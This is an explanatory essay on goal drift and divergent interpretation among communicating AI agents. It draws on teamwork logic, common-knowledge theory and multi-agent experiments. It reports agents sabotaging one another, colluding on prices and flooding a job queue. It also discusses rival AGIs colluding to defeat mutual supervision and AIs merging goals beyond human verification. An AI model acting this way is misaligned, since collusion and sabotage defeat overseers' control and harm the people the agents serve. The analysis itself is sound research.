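# Goal drift and divergent interpretation among AI agents that communicate at machine speed

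## Agents, messages and what it means to share a goal

In current work on language models, an AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, read the results and act again. Goal drift occurs when an agent or a group of agents shifts over time away from the goal that people gave it. Divergent interpretation occurs when several agents receive the same instruction and act on different readings of it. Both have become practical problems because developers now set dozens or hundreds of agents to work on one task. These agents exchange messages at machine speed, meaning that many rounds pass before a person can read and respond.

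Whether communicating so much keeps a group of agents on its goal depends on what "sharing a goal" means. Some of the confusion about this comes from using the phrase to mean several things.

### How one agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model plus software scaffolding: tools, communication protocols and memory systems. The scaffolding gives the model text to process. If the model's output calls a tool, for example to run a command on a computer, the scaffolding runs the command, adds the result to the text and gives the model the longer text. This loop repeats until the model makes no more tool calls or the loop reaches a limit.

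A model's context is the text available to it at a given step. It usually begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that state the agent's goal. The user's requests, messages from other agents, tool results and the agent's own earlier output are added after it. In practice, therefore, an agent's goal is a passage near the start of a growing body of text.

Agents differ only in their context, scaffolding and underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an account of experiments at the AI company that makes the Claude models. When all three match, agents behave more alike than people do. In one run, 30 agents started at the same moment on the same model, and 18 of them independently chose the same name for a new code branch. Copies of one model are therefore likely to begin with similar readings of a task, but their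 contexts diverge as each does its own work.

When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that its output would count as planning if a person had produced it. They make no claim about the underlying mechanism. Statements about an agent's beliefs and goals are best read the same way.

### How a group divides its work

In the most common arrangement, a lead agent (or orchestrator) splits up a task and assigns the parts to helpers (or subagents). Anthropic built its Research feature this way. The helpers search in parallel, each with its own context, and condense what they find for the lead, according to an Anthropic passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. On an internal evaluation, Anthropic found that a Claude Opus 4 lead with helpers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%.

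When a lead agent divides work among helpers, the purpose of the task can get lost at either hand-over, because a helper works from what the lead wrote to it and the lead gets back a summary. Osmani, in *Claude Code Swarms*, sees an advantage in giving a testing agent the tests as context without the three-hour planning discussion. This probably does improve the tests, but the planning discussion is also likely to contain the reasons for the task.

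Agents communicate in two ways. One agent's output can go straight into another's context, as with the inboxes in the agent teams that Osmani describes. Or agents can use a shared record, such as a file, forum, database or code repository, that all of them can read and write. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents work on one codebase without active human intervention, and over nearly 2,000 sessions they produced a 100,000-line compiler. A shared record outlasts any one agent's context and lets agents affect each other without exchanging messages. But an entry reaches another agent only when that agent looks it up, and the agent that wrote it may never learn who has read it.

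A group of agents can also work without a lead. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search for security flaws. Nobody assigned roles, but the agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because about half of its finds were outside the directories that the separate agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The task was also forgiving, because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil anyone else's work.

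Groups have since grown well beyond that size. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports a mathematical proof by one lead and 999 helpers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents, some of them in networks of 256.

### Same words, same outcome, mutual belief

The 45 agents shared a goal in the sense that their prompts contained the same words. This is easy to arrange and check, but it guarantees little. Anthropic gives the example of the instruction "buy me new shoes", which leaves the size, budget and date unstated. The same words can even set agents against each other, as when two agents are each told to win a prize that only one can win.

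That case comes from Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sets a stricter standard for common interest, which requires agents to have identical preferences over outcomes, like teammates who win or lose together. People rarely meet this standard, since even a player who wants the team to win may also want to score the winning point. AI agents can meet it more easily, because a developer can give them exactly the same objective. Their instructions can still differ. A lead agent may tell one helper to write a program and another to find faults in it, and both then have the same goal of a working program.

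Agents that aim at the same outcome may not know each other's aims, and each may hold back because it cannot tell whether the others will do their part. In the strict sense, a shared goal is therefore an objective that several agents pursue and that each believes the others pursue too. Theorists of teamwork also require mutual belief, meaning that each agent believes they all pursue the objective, believes that the others believe this too, and so on.

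### Joint persistent goals

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave a precise account of this last sense in *Teamwork* (1991), which starts from the difference between traffic and a convoy. Drivers who set out together as a convoy are a team, while drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they act at the same time and road signs coordinate them.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, test the idea that two drivers share a goal if each intends to do his part and both know this. In their example, driver A is to lead driver B until B knows the way home. If A realises that he has no idea where B lives, his goal has become impossible, so he may drop it and speed away. If B recognises a street, he may count the goal as achieved and pull over. Worse, the arrangement can collapse when neither of these things has happened. If B stops because of engine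 trouble, A may think that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this misunderstanding and be afraid to stop.

Their remedy is the joint persistent goal. Let *p* be the goal and *q* the reason for having it. Agents *x* and *y* have a joint persistent goal to achieve *p* when these conditions hold:

- they mutually believe that *p* is not yet true;
- they mutually believe that both of them want *p* to become true;
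- until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has *p* as a weak goal.

In symbols, with MB for mutual belief, MG for mutual goal, WMG for the mutual belief in weak goals, and □¬*p* for "*p* will never be true":

JPG(*x*, *y*, *p*, *q*) = MB(¬*p*) ∧ MG(*p*) ∧ UNTIL [MB(*p*) ∨ MB(□¬*p*) ∨ MB(¬*q*)] WMG(*p*)

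The definition of a shared goal depends mainly on the weak goal. An agent has *p* as a weak goal if it does not believe *p* is true and wants it to become true. It also has *p* as a weak goal if it has found out that *p* is true, or never will be, and now wants to make that mutually believed. *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (Smith and Cohen) adds the case in which the agent finds that *q* has lapsed.

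A requirement that both agents want *p* until they agree that it is over would fail just when the team needs it, because an agent that privately discovers *p* to be impossible cannot rationally go on wanting it. The weaker condition lets that agent stop work on *p*. Levesque and colleagues prove that its commitment to *p* is then replaced by a commitment to make the status of *p* known, which lasts until there is mutual belief on the matter. In the convoy, B has to signal before he turns off. Levesque and colleagues also prove that neither agent may drop *p* merely because it suspects the other of having done so.

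Teams of this sort have to start somehow, and Smith and Cohen show that a request followed by a confirmation is enough, given two assumptions. The agents must mutually know that both messages occurred. They must also be sincere, so that no agent wants another to believe something false. Levesque and colleagues assume besides that mutual belief is always attainable, which is a large thing to assume about messages that may get lost. (The same difficulty arises for common knowledge, a fact that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end.)

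Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork*, could not see how the formalism went beyond the everyday idea of acting together, and thought it too far from any real implementation. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* is evidence against the second criticism, because Tambe had built on the theory after a run of failures with simulated helicopter pilots in 1995 and 1996. In one exercise, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. In another, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle and told no one, so the company planned an unnecessary detour around it. Both pilots had the information that a team task was over, but their programs did not require them to share it.

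A duty to report could not prevent every failure. When a scout crashed into a hillside, the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its message. Tambe's system, STEAM, therefore also made team members monitor one another and reorganise when a role fell empty. It also made them agree on each step that the whole team had to take, since members with the same joint goal could otherwise choose methods that cancel each other out. Stone (2005), in the lecture slides *Autonomous Multiagent Systems*, credits STEAM with a general solution to several of these failures and lists overhead as a drawback of joint goals, because each one automatically creates a goal to communicate its status.

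Smith and Cohen present the formulas as a specification that a designer can hold agents to, so the agents themselves don't need to reason in logic. A designer can test a language-model agent the same way, by checking whether it tells the other agents when it finds the task finished, impossible or pointless.

### Drift and divergent interpretation

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells three agents to "make the site faster". Agent A takes this to mean that pages should load sooner on customers' phones, and it shrinks the pictures. Agent B takes it to mean that the server should handle more orders per second, and it rewrites the database queries. Agent C starts on the pictures, like A, but is repeatedly delayed by the slow tool that assembles the site's code, so it tries to speed up the tool. A day later C is working only on the tool, which is now quicker for the shop's programmers, but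 this work hasn't made the pages load any faster for customers.

A and B show divergent interpretation. They understood the instruction differently from the first minute, and neither has changed since. C shows goal drift. It could have described its task correctly on the first morning, and only a comparison with its own earlier work reveals that something has gone wrong. An observer who checks all three agents once, at the start, can therefore catch the split between A and B but will miss the drift in C. Someone who follows only A for a week will see no change and may conclude that nothing is wrong. The two problems also need different remedies, because a clearer instruction would have settled the matter between A and B, whereas C already understood the instruction.

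The joint persistent goal gives little protection against either. Its definition assumes that *p* is fixed and the same for every agent. A and B could exchange a request and a confirmation about "making the site faster" and each come away with a different *p*. C has never concluded that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, so its duty to report never takes effect. The theory covers agents that stop pursuing a goal and have grounds for stopping, but not agents that drift from one goal to another without noticing.

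### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of agent groups by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to align their behaviour. In one experiment, they further trained one model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules. The American-trained model pulled right and the Indian-trained one pulled left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

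Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though all could have gained. Anthropic produced it by telling three agents, none of which initially knew about the others, to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. They soon began sabotaging one another's work. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Anthropic had three to eight agents set prices as rival sellers and gave them a private channel. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

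Drift and divergent interpretation do not fit neatly into any one category of this scheme. Miscoordination, as Hammond and colleagues define it, requires "a mutual and clear objective", which A and B do not have. They look like a badly coordinated team to the shop's owner, but their goals put them closer to a mild conflict, which C may join on the second day. Reid and colleagues instead classify failures by mechanism, and they list misinterpretation between agents as a separate failure that can occur even when a single organisation controls every agent.

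Hammond and colleagues expect faster and richer communication to help most with miscoordination. If agents want the same thing, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since none has a reason to lie. The exceptions are split-second decisions, cases where communication takes too many resources, and unfamiliar situations in which agents do not realise that there is anything to coordinate. They are less hopeful about conflict, where greater general ability may make the outcome worse. In the pricing game, the private channel made explicit collusion easy, though the sellers also matched prices to the penny without it, through a public listings board.

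The prospects for A, B and C are less clear. Messages could expose both the split and the drift if one agent states what it thinks "faster" means and another compares this with its own reading or with the owner's original words. Exchanging messages more often gives them more chances to do so, but each agent has a task that seems clear to it and no evident reason to raise the matter.

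## Copying, merging and inspecting: ways AI agents could hold the same goal

The three agents in the online shop had only words to give them a common goal, as human colleagues do. Software allows other methods. A developer can run one model many times over. Two agents could in principle hand their resources to a successor that serves both, and an agent might read another's program before trusting it. Some writers on AI safety conclude that AI agents could share goals more exactly than people can. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

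1. Digital information fixes an AI agent's goal, and a computer can copy that information without error.
2. Copies with the same goal will work for the same outcome.
3. Agents with different goals would often gain by avoiding conflict, and they can avoid it by building a successor with a compromise goal.
4. Agents can check that a partner or a successor really has the promised goal.

Developers already copy models every day. The other steps are more doubtful.

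### Many copies of one model

A company that had trained one artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person) would have good reason to run many copies and let them share what they learned, forming a collective AGI. The members would need a common language, so people might understand the collective's workings more easily than those of a single large system, unless the members could send each other arbitrary data. The collective could also reorganise itself more easily. But it would be harder to retrain, because developers would have to work out how much each member contributed to a joint result. Its members might also have conflicting goals, which would probably make the collective less goal-directed than a single AGI, although competition among them could still lead it to behave dangerously.

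A critic can reply that there is no sharp line between one AI and many, but one test is to imagine cutting every cable between two sets of computers. If both sides would still pursue goals, there were at least two agents before the cut. Today's agents clearly count as separate by this test, since each runs its own loop on its own context.

The separate contexts matter because the copies share only their weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), while an agent's assigned goal is in its context. The three agents that sabotaged one another's rewrites in Anthropic's experiment were instances of a single model, and they quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose. One participant in the 2023 forum discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* doubts that cooperation is trivial even with a near-copy of oneself.

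Exact copying can even create a conflict. Suppose someone copies an agent whose goal is "my own survival". Both agents' goals have the same wording, but "my" refers to a different agent in each. If only one computer remains for the agents to run on, they are rivals. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from the research organisation Forethought, raises this problem for digital emulations of human brains, since each copy would pursue its own happiness. A goal such as "the shop's pages load within two seconds" avoids the problem because it doesn't mention who pursues it. Everyday instructions often do refer to the agent. For example, "Get your change accepted" sets two copies against each other if their changes are incompatible.

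### When copies behave identically

Copies with matching contexts as well as matching weights tend to do the same thing. Eighteen of 30 agents independently chose the same branch name, "mvp-game-loop". In several runs of a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several of Anthropic's agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic also asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

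The 18 agents showed only that similar inputs to one model produce similar outputs. None of this is coordination, which requires each agent to take account of the others' choices when making its own. Coordinating often means doing different things. For example, one of two drivers waits at a narrow bridge, and thirty programmers starting separate pieces of work need separate branch names.

The prisoner's dilemma is a harder test, because here the players do well by making the same choice, provided it is the right one. In the usual version, each of two players either cooperates or defects. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. Copies might still both cooperate, since a copy can reason that the other will reach the same conclusion.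 The only possible outcomes are then 3 points each or 1 point each, so it should cooperate.

Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. They all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that being alike is enough to make agents cooperate. Anthropic doesn't report the payoffs or the number of runs, so it's hard to tell how often copies would fail this way.

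Similar agents also make correlated errors. Suppose that three reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will miss it only 2.8% of the time. If the reviewers are copies that always err together, a majority will miss it 10% of the time, so the second and third reviews add nothing. A whole group could misread the goal in the same way, without any agent persuading another.

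Anthropic saw an extreme case when it asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other means of coordinating, they flooded the system with programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects more variety among agents in real use, because their contexts will differ and they won't all run on Claude models.

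### Preserving a goal for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* takes the copying argument furthest, claiming that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a complex goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Writing preserves goals poorly because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. An institution with AGI could store a whole digital mind and consult it about new cases.

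Error correction would keep the stored mind intact. The simplest method is to store each piece of data several times and use the majority value. The chance that random damage will alter the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. A computer can protect its calculations by doing each part on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common result. For a calculation of *w* operations, this takes on the order of *w* log *w* operations, which remains manageable even when *w* is huge. If the institution also keeps copies all over the world, only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy the goal.

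This reasoning assumes that hardware errors are independent, that someone can build an AGI with the intended goal, and that no rival is strong enough to disrupt the institution. *AGI and Lock-in* considers the alignment problem solvable in this setting, because human-level AI would be enough and an institution without serious rivals could use slow and inefficient methods.

A more basic difficulty is that a goal can change while every program runs correctly, and error correction protects only stored data and the running of programs. An AGI has to learn about the world to act in it. If its goal is mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as people's goals seem to be, new knowledge may shift it. The concepts used to express the goal may also change in meaning. Agent C in the online shop drifted in this way as its context grew, though the model's weights presumably stayed exactly the same.

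Several of Forethought's remedies rely on copies that have learned less. The institution can often reset its systems to a well-tested state, and it can have less experienced systems supervise more experienced ones. For an important decision, it can start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each a different summary of the case and have them compare conclusions. It can also take a majority vote among systems with slightly different backgrounds, but this removes only drift that is effectively random. Anthropic's observations suggest that copies of one model share many of their errors, so voting would probably correct goals less well than it corrects damaged data.

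*AGI and Lock-in* argues firmly that information can be preserved, but less firmly that drift can be prevented, because it can't rule out every source of drift. As a last resort, the institution could forbid philosophical inquiry or even halt technological change, so that its systems never encountered a case the original goal didn't cover.

### Merging two agents

Agents that start with different goals could come to share one by merging. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai (2019) writes that AIs will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, for example by merging. Each agent would have a utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number for how good it is, and the merged agent would pursue a combination of the two functions.

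*Values handshakes*, an entry in an online reference on AI, quotes an illustration by the writer Scott Alexander. One AI aims to turn the universe into paperclips, and another aims to turn it into thumbtacks. Both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They avoid the war by rewriting themselves as a single AI that pursues a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks.

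Some made-up figures help to show which weights each side would accept. Suppose there are 100 tonnes of metal. Half of it is better for paperclips: a tonne makes two boxes of paperclips or one of thumbtacks. The other half is better for thumbtacks: a tonne makes two boxes of thumbtacks or one of paperclips. A war would destroy a fifth of each kind, and the winner could make 120 boxes of its own product from the rest. The paperclip AI therefore expects 0.6 × 120 = 72 boxes from a war, and the thumbtack AI expects 0.4 × 120 = 48. If they merge and give paperclips the weight *w*, the successor maximises

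*U* = *w* × (boxes of paperclips) + (1 − *w*) × (boxes of thumbtacks)

| Weight on paperclips | Boxes of paperclips | Boxes of thumbtacks | Who prefers this to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 0 | 150 | Only the thumbtack AI |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 100 | 100 | Both |
| Above 2/3 | 150 | 0 | Only the paperclip AI |

A weight of 0.6 suits both. The successor uses each kind of metal for the product that metal is better for. Alexander also sees this advantage over a treaty that gives each side half the universe.

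The odds of victory limit what the two AIs can agree on. If the paperclip AI had a 90% chance of winning, it would expect 108 boxes from a war and would turn down a merger that gave it 100. No weight except exactly 2/3 could satisfy both sides. They could still agree on a lottery, with a 20% chance of a successor that makes only paperclips and an 80% chance of one that makes both products. The paperclip AI would expect 110 boxes from the lottery, compared with 108 from a war, and the thumbtack AI would expect 80, compared with 12. If all the metal were alike, even Alexander's 60-40 case would need a lottery, because a successor with a weight of 0.6 would turn every tonne into paperclips. The loser of a lottery would have a strong reason to back out, so the handover would have to be irreversible.

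Alexander's AIs also agree about the odds, and a merger is less stable when the parties' beliefs differ. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) examines Pareto-optimal policies, where no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. Such a policy gives each party's goals a fixed weight if the parties share the same beliefs. Otherwise, the merged agent has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the agent then observes.

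Suppose the weights are 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for thumbtacks, and something happens that the paperclip AI had thought 20% likely and the thumbtack AI 80% likely. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.12 and 0.32, which rescale to about 0.27 and 0.73. The weight on paperclips is now below a third, so the successor will turn all its remaining metal into thumbtacks. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) explains that such an agent has to use each party's own beliefs when it judges how far a decision favours that party. Both parties can agree to this beforehand because each expects its own predictions to do better. But someone who saw only the successor's behaviour might well mistake the change for goal drift.

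Some ways of combining agents don't benefit all of them. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They prove that a weighted average of the distributions can never leave every agent strictly better off. Logarithmic pooling raises each probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. It can leave every agent strictly better off, but only when there are at least three possible outcomes.

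The main objection to merging is that present models have no explicit utility function to combine. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* points out that if future AIs also lack one, saying they could merge is not much better than saying people could. One reply in the same discussion is that self-improving AIs will probably acquire explicit goals, because these are easier to protect from drift and manipulation and make coordination easier. Another is that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate over a successor and build it together. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, suggest that an AGI might change its own utility function to cooperate and bargain better. This would make merging easier, but an AI might also adopt more extreme demands just to get a larger weight.

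For current AI agents, the nearest equivalent of a merger is a system prompt that contains both goals. The model must then trade them off, and copies may do this differently.

Dai is also concerned about what merging would do to human control. An AI is corrigible if it allows people to shut it down or change it. Such an AI seems unable to merge with one that isn't corrigible, so it would miss the advantages of merging. The economist Robin Hanson hopes that AIs will keep the peace among themselves with laws that also protect people's property. Dai doubts this, because AIs that can merge would have little need for such laws.

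### Reading each other's code

An agent that gives its resources to a successor, or cooperates first, needs to know that the other side will keep its promise. People rely on reputation and courts for this, but programs could inspect each other instead, as the theory of program equilibrium shows. In this theory, each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program, and each program can read the other before choosing whether to cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) traces the idea to Tennenholtz (2004).

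Suppose both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is the same as this one, otherwise defect". Both then get 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1 point, so neither gains by switching. The rule is fragile, because one changed character in a harmless comment would make both programs defect. A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. In theory, even in a game played only once, programs that read each other can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone.

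Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models read such programs. They asked the models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed the comments and the revealing class names. When they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84.2% of the time. The models did worse on programs that made random choices.

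Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play each other over ten rounds of revision, and each agent could study its opponent's previous program. Some agents were told to deceive when it would benefit them, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents. This is encouraging, although an error rate of about one in eight would be high for an irreversible commitment. The strategies in the reading test also came from a public library, so their programmers had no reason to hide how the strategies worked from a language model.

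Models are much harder to read than these programs. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, and *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's weights to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. An agent could run a copy of its partner in test situations instead, but the partner may behave differently when the stakes are real. Another suggestion is for two AIs to build the successor together, with each watching every step. This would prove which weights the successor has, but if neither AI can interpret those weights, they still won't know what it will do.

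Agents can avoid part of the problem by committing to let a short program make the decision. The commitment then covers only what the program controls. An agent could bind itself to a price this way, but it would be much harder to write a program that commits it to "make the site faster" in the sense the owner meant.

### Would rival AGIs work together?

The ability to merge or inspect each other would undermine one proposal for controlling AGIs. Several AGIs with goals opposed to ours would probably also have goals opposed to each other's, so people might have them supervise one another and reward those that report misconduct. A common counter-argument is that the AGIs would find it easier to make a deal with each other than with people. They could agree on a successor that serves a weighted sum of their goals, and people could not join the agreement if they had no way to verify it. Even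 without such a successor, the AGIs would exchange far more messages with each other than with people, which would give them more chances to protect their interests.

This outcome is not inevitable. AGIs that partly share human goals could side with people against the other AGIs. Colonial powers often fought each other, and some of the peoples they encountered did better than others by choosing their allies well. An AI that answers single requests and keeps no memory between them has little opportunity to negotiate.

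The engineer Eric Drexler develops this last point in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and know all this about one another, and hardest among many different systems with limited communication, especially if a single defector can expose the rest. Designers also have practical reasons to prefer the second arrangement, because competing systems produce better plans and varied critics catch more faults. People, advised by AI, then choose between the plans. Drexler wants to refute the claim that superintelligent systems will always collude, so he only needs to show that some workable arrangement prevents it.

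Developers may not build such arrangements, because running many copies of the best model is cheaper than maintaining several different ones. Copies may support each other's deceptions even when their inputs differ, so a careful designer would give agreement among any number of copies no more weight than one copy's answer. Anthropic's pricing game was close to Drexler's worst case, because a few similar agents interacted over many rounds. They matched prices even without their private channel, so restricting communication is unlikely to prevent collusion unless the agents also differ.

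## What exchanging messages can settle among agents that want the same thing

Agents that cannot merge or read each other's weights have to rely on messages. Since the 1970s, economists and computer scientists have been testing whether agents that want the same outcome can settle any question between them by exchanging enough messages. Most had people or simple programs in mind, but several of their results hold for agents of any kind.

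### The coordinated attack problem

Two divisions of an army camp on two hills above a valley where the enemy is waiting. If both attack at the same time, they will win, but if only one attacks, it will lose. General A wants to attack at dawn. He can reach General B only by messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

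Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, follow the generals through a night on which every messenger happens to arrive:

1. A sends the message "attack at dawn". B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it. A will not attack yet, because the messenger may have failed to arrive.
2. B sends an acknowledgement. A now knows that B knows the plan. But B cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and he knows that A will not attack without it, so B will not attack yet either.
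3. A acknowledges the acknowledgement. Now A cannot tell whether his latest message arrived, so he is in the position that B was in a step earlier.

No number of messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. The proof starts with zero messages, in which case B never hears of the plan and there is no joint attack. Now suppose that *k* messages are too few but *k* + 1 are enough. The general who sends the last message cannot tell whether it arrives, so he must attack either way. Since the two always attack together, the other general must also attack whether or not he receives it. The last message therefore makes no difference, and *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. Any method that never lets one general attack alone will therefore prevent both from ever attacking.

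What the generals lack is common knowledge. In symbols, with E for "everyone knows", common knowledge of *p* is

C*p* = E*p* ∧ EE*p* ∧ EEE*p* ∧ …

Each message that arrives adds at most one layer. Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed simultaneous attack requires common knowledge of the attack. They also prove that if a channel can lose messages, nothing becomes common knowledge through it that would not have become common knowledge in complete silence. (Two generals with perfect clocks do have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.)

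A finite number of layers is enough for some tasks. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both already knew. But Alice did not know that Bob knew it, since Bob would have seen no mud if her own face had been clean. The father then asks each child whether they can prove their own face is muddy, and both answer no. When he asks again, both can answer yes, because each realises from the other's first answer that the other must have seen a muddy face. Telling each child privately that at least one was muddy would not have helped. In a group of AI agents, a post in a channel that everyone reads also conveys more than the same words sent to separate private inboxes.

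Agents can also have common knowledge from the start. Licensed drivers all have common knowledge of what a red light means, and a designer can build information into every processor before it joins a network. A goal in a system prompt can work this way, provided that every agent always gets the same prompt and the prompt includes that fact. The wording of the goal is then common knowledge before anyone sends a message. But if the owner of the online shop changes the goal on the second day, the change has to travel by message, like the general's order.

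### Weaker kinds of common knowledge

Uncertain delivery times can prevent common knowledge even when every message arrives. Suppose two processors, R2 and D2, both know that any message between them arrives either at once or after ε seconds. R2 sends D2 a message without a timestamp. R2 has to wait ε seconds to be sure that D2 has received it. D2 does not know how long the message took, so it also has to wait before it can be sure that R2 knows it arrived, and R2 has to allow for that wait. Each further layer of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds. Common knowledge requires infinitely many layers, so the processors never reach it.

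If every message took exactly ε seconds, the processors would have common knowledge after ε seconds, even if that were a year. The obstacle is uncertainty about the delay, not its length. A shared clock removes the obstacle, because the sender can state the sending time in the message. Real systems always have some uncertainty about timing, so strictly speaking they never gain new common knowledge, and neither do people.

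People and computers coordinate anyway, since few tasks require them to act at exactly the same instant. Halpern and Moses define three weaker states that are often enough:

| State | What it means | What it typically needs |
|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | Everyone comes to know the fact within the same interval of length ε, and knows that this is so | Every message reaches everyone, at times that differ by at most ε |
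| Eventual common knowledge | Everyone comes to know the fact at some time, and knows that this is so | Every message arrives, however late |
| Timestamped common knowledge | Everyone knows the fact when their own clock shows time *T*, and knows that this is so | A known limit on delays and on the difference between clocks |

The first of these allows actions that are guaranteed to happen within ε of one another. Distributed databases work roughly this way. Their sites record a transaction at slightly different times, so their histories are briefly inconsistent.

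None of the three states helps the generals, because their channel can lose every message. Halpern and Moses prove that the generals cannot even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually attack too. But they can make this very likely. Suppose A sends several messengers and attacks at dawn regardless, while B attacks if at least one messenger reaches him. If each messenger gets through 90% of the time, independently of the others, A will attack alone one time in a thousand with three messengers and one time in a million with six.

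### What faster delivery improves

Faster communication can make a message more likely to arrive and reduce ε, the spread in arrival times. An agent that can send a thousand messages in the time of one ride across the valley can repeat an order until it is almost certain to arrive, unless one broken link stops every copy. If faster delivery also cuts ε from an hour to ten milliseconds, agents will act on different information for at most ten milliseconds, and a hundred layers of mutual knowledge will take one second.

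However fast they exchange messages, agents still cannot work through infinitely many layers of knowledge about one another's knowledge, and a channel that might stop delivering messages cannot guarantee that they coordinate. If every message is certain to arrive but there is no limit on the delay, the agents can have eventual common knowledge, but they cannot use the channel to ensure that they all act within a fixed time of one another.

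A message reaches a language model agent only when it enters the agent's context. An agent that works on a task for 20 minutes before checking its inbox may read a message up to 20 minutes late, even on an instant network. Checking more often would shorten this delay more than a faster connection would.

These limits rarely matter much for keeping a group on its goal. The agents working on the shop's website need to adopt the same reading of "faster" before they do much work on the wrong thing, but not at the same instant. A reliable channel is enough for that, though agreeing on which reading is right is harder.

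### Agreeing on an estimate

A theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 makes agreement look almost unavoidable. It concerns agents that hold probabilities and meets its strongest form under four conditions:

- the agents revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence;
- they have a common prior, meaning that they gave every possible state of the world the same probability before they saw any evidence;
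- they are honest;
- their current estimates of some quantity are common knowledge between them.

Their estimates must then be equal, even if neither agent has any idea what evidence the other has seen.

Agents can reach the same estimate without describing their evidence to each other. For example, two servers each have a 50% chance of being faulty, whatever the state of the other. One agent has found a fault in the first server, so it expects 75% of the servers to be faulty. Another has found the second server to be sound, so it expects 25%. When the first agent announces 75%, the second can work out that the first server is faulty and changes its estimate to 50%. When it announces this, the first agent can work out that the second server is sound and also changes its estimate to 50%.

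In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proved that such a conversation need not be absurdly long when each side has more evidence, though he had expected the opposite. He counts two agents as agreeing if their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. If they take turns announcing their exact estimates, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages.

He tracks the average of each agent's squared estimate over all possible states of the world. While the agents are still likely to disagree by more than ε, each message leaves the receiver's average more than δε² above the sender's. The average can never exceed 1, so this can continue for at most 1/(δε²) messages.

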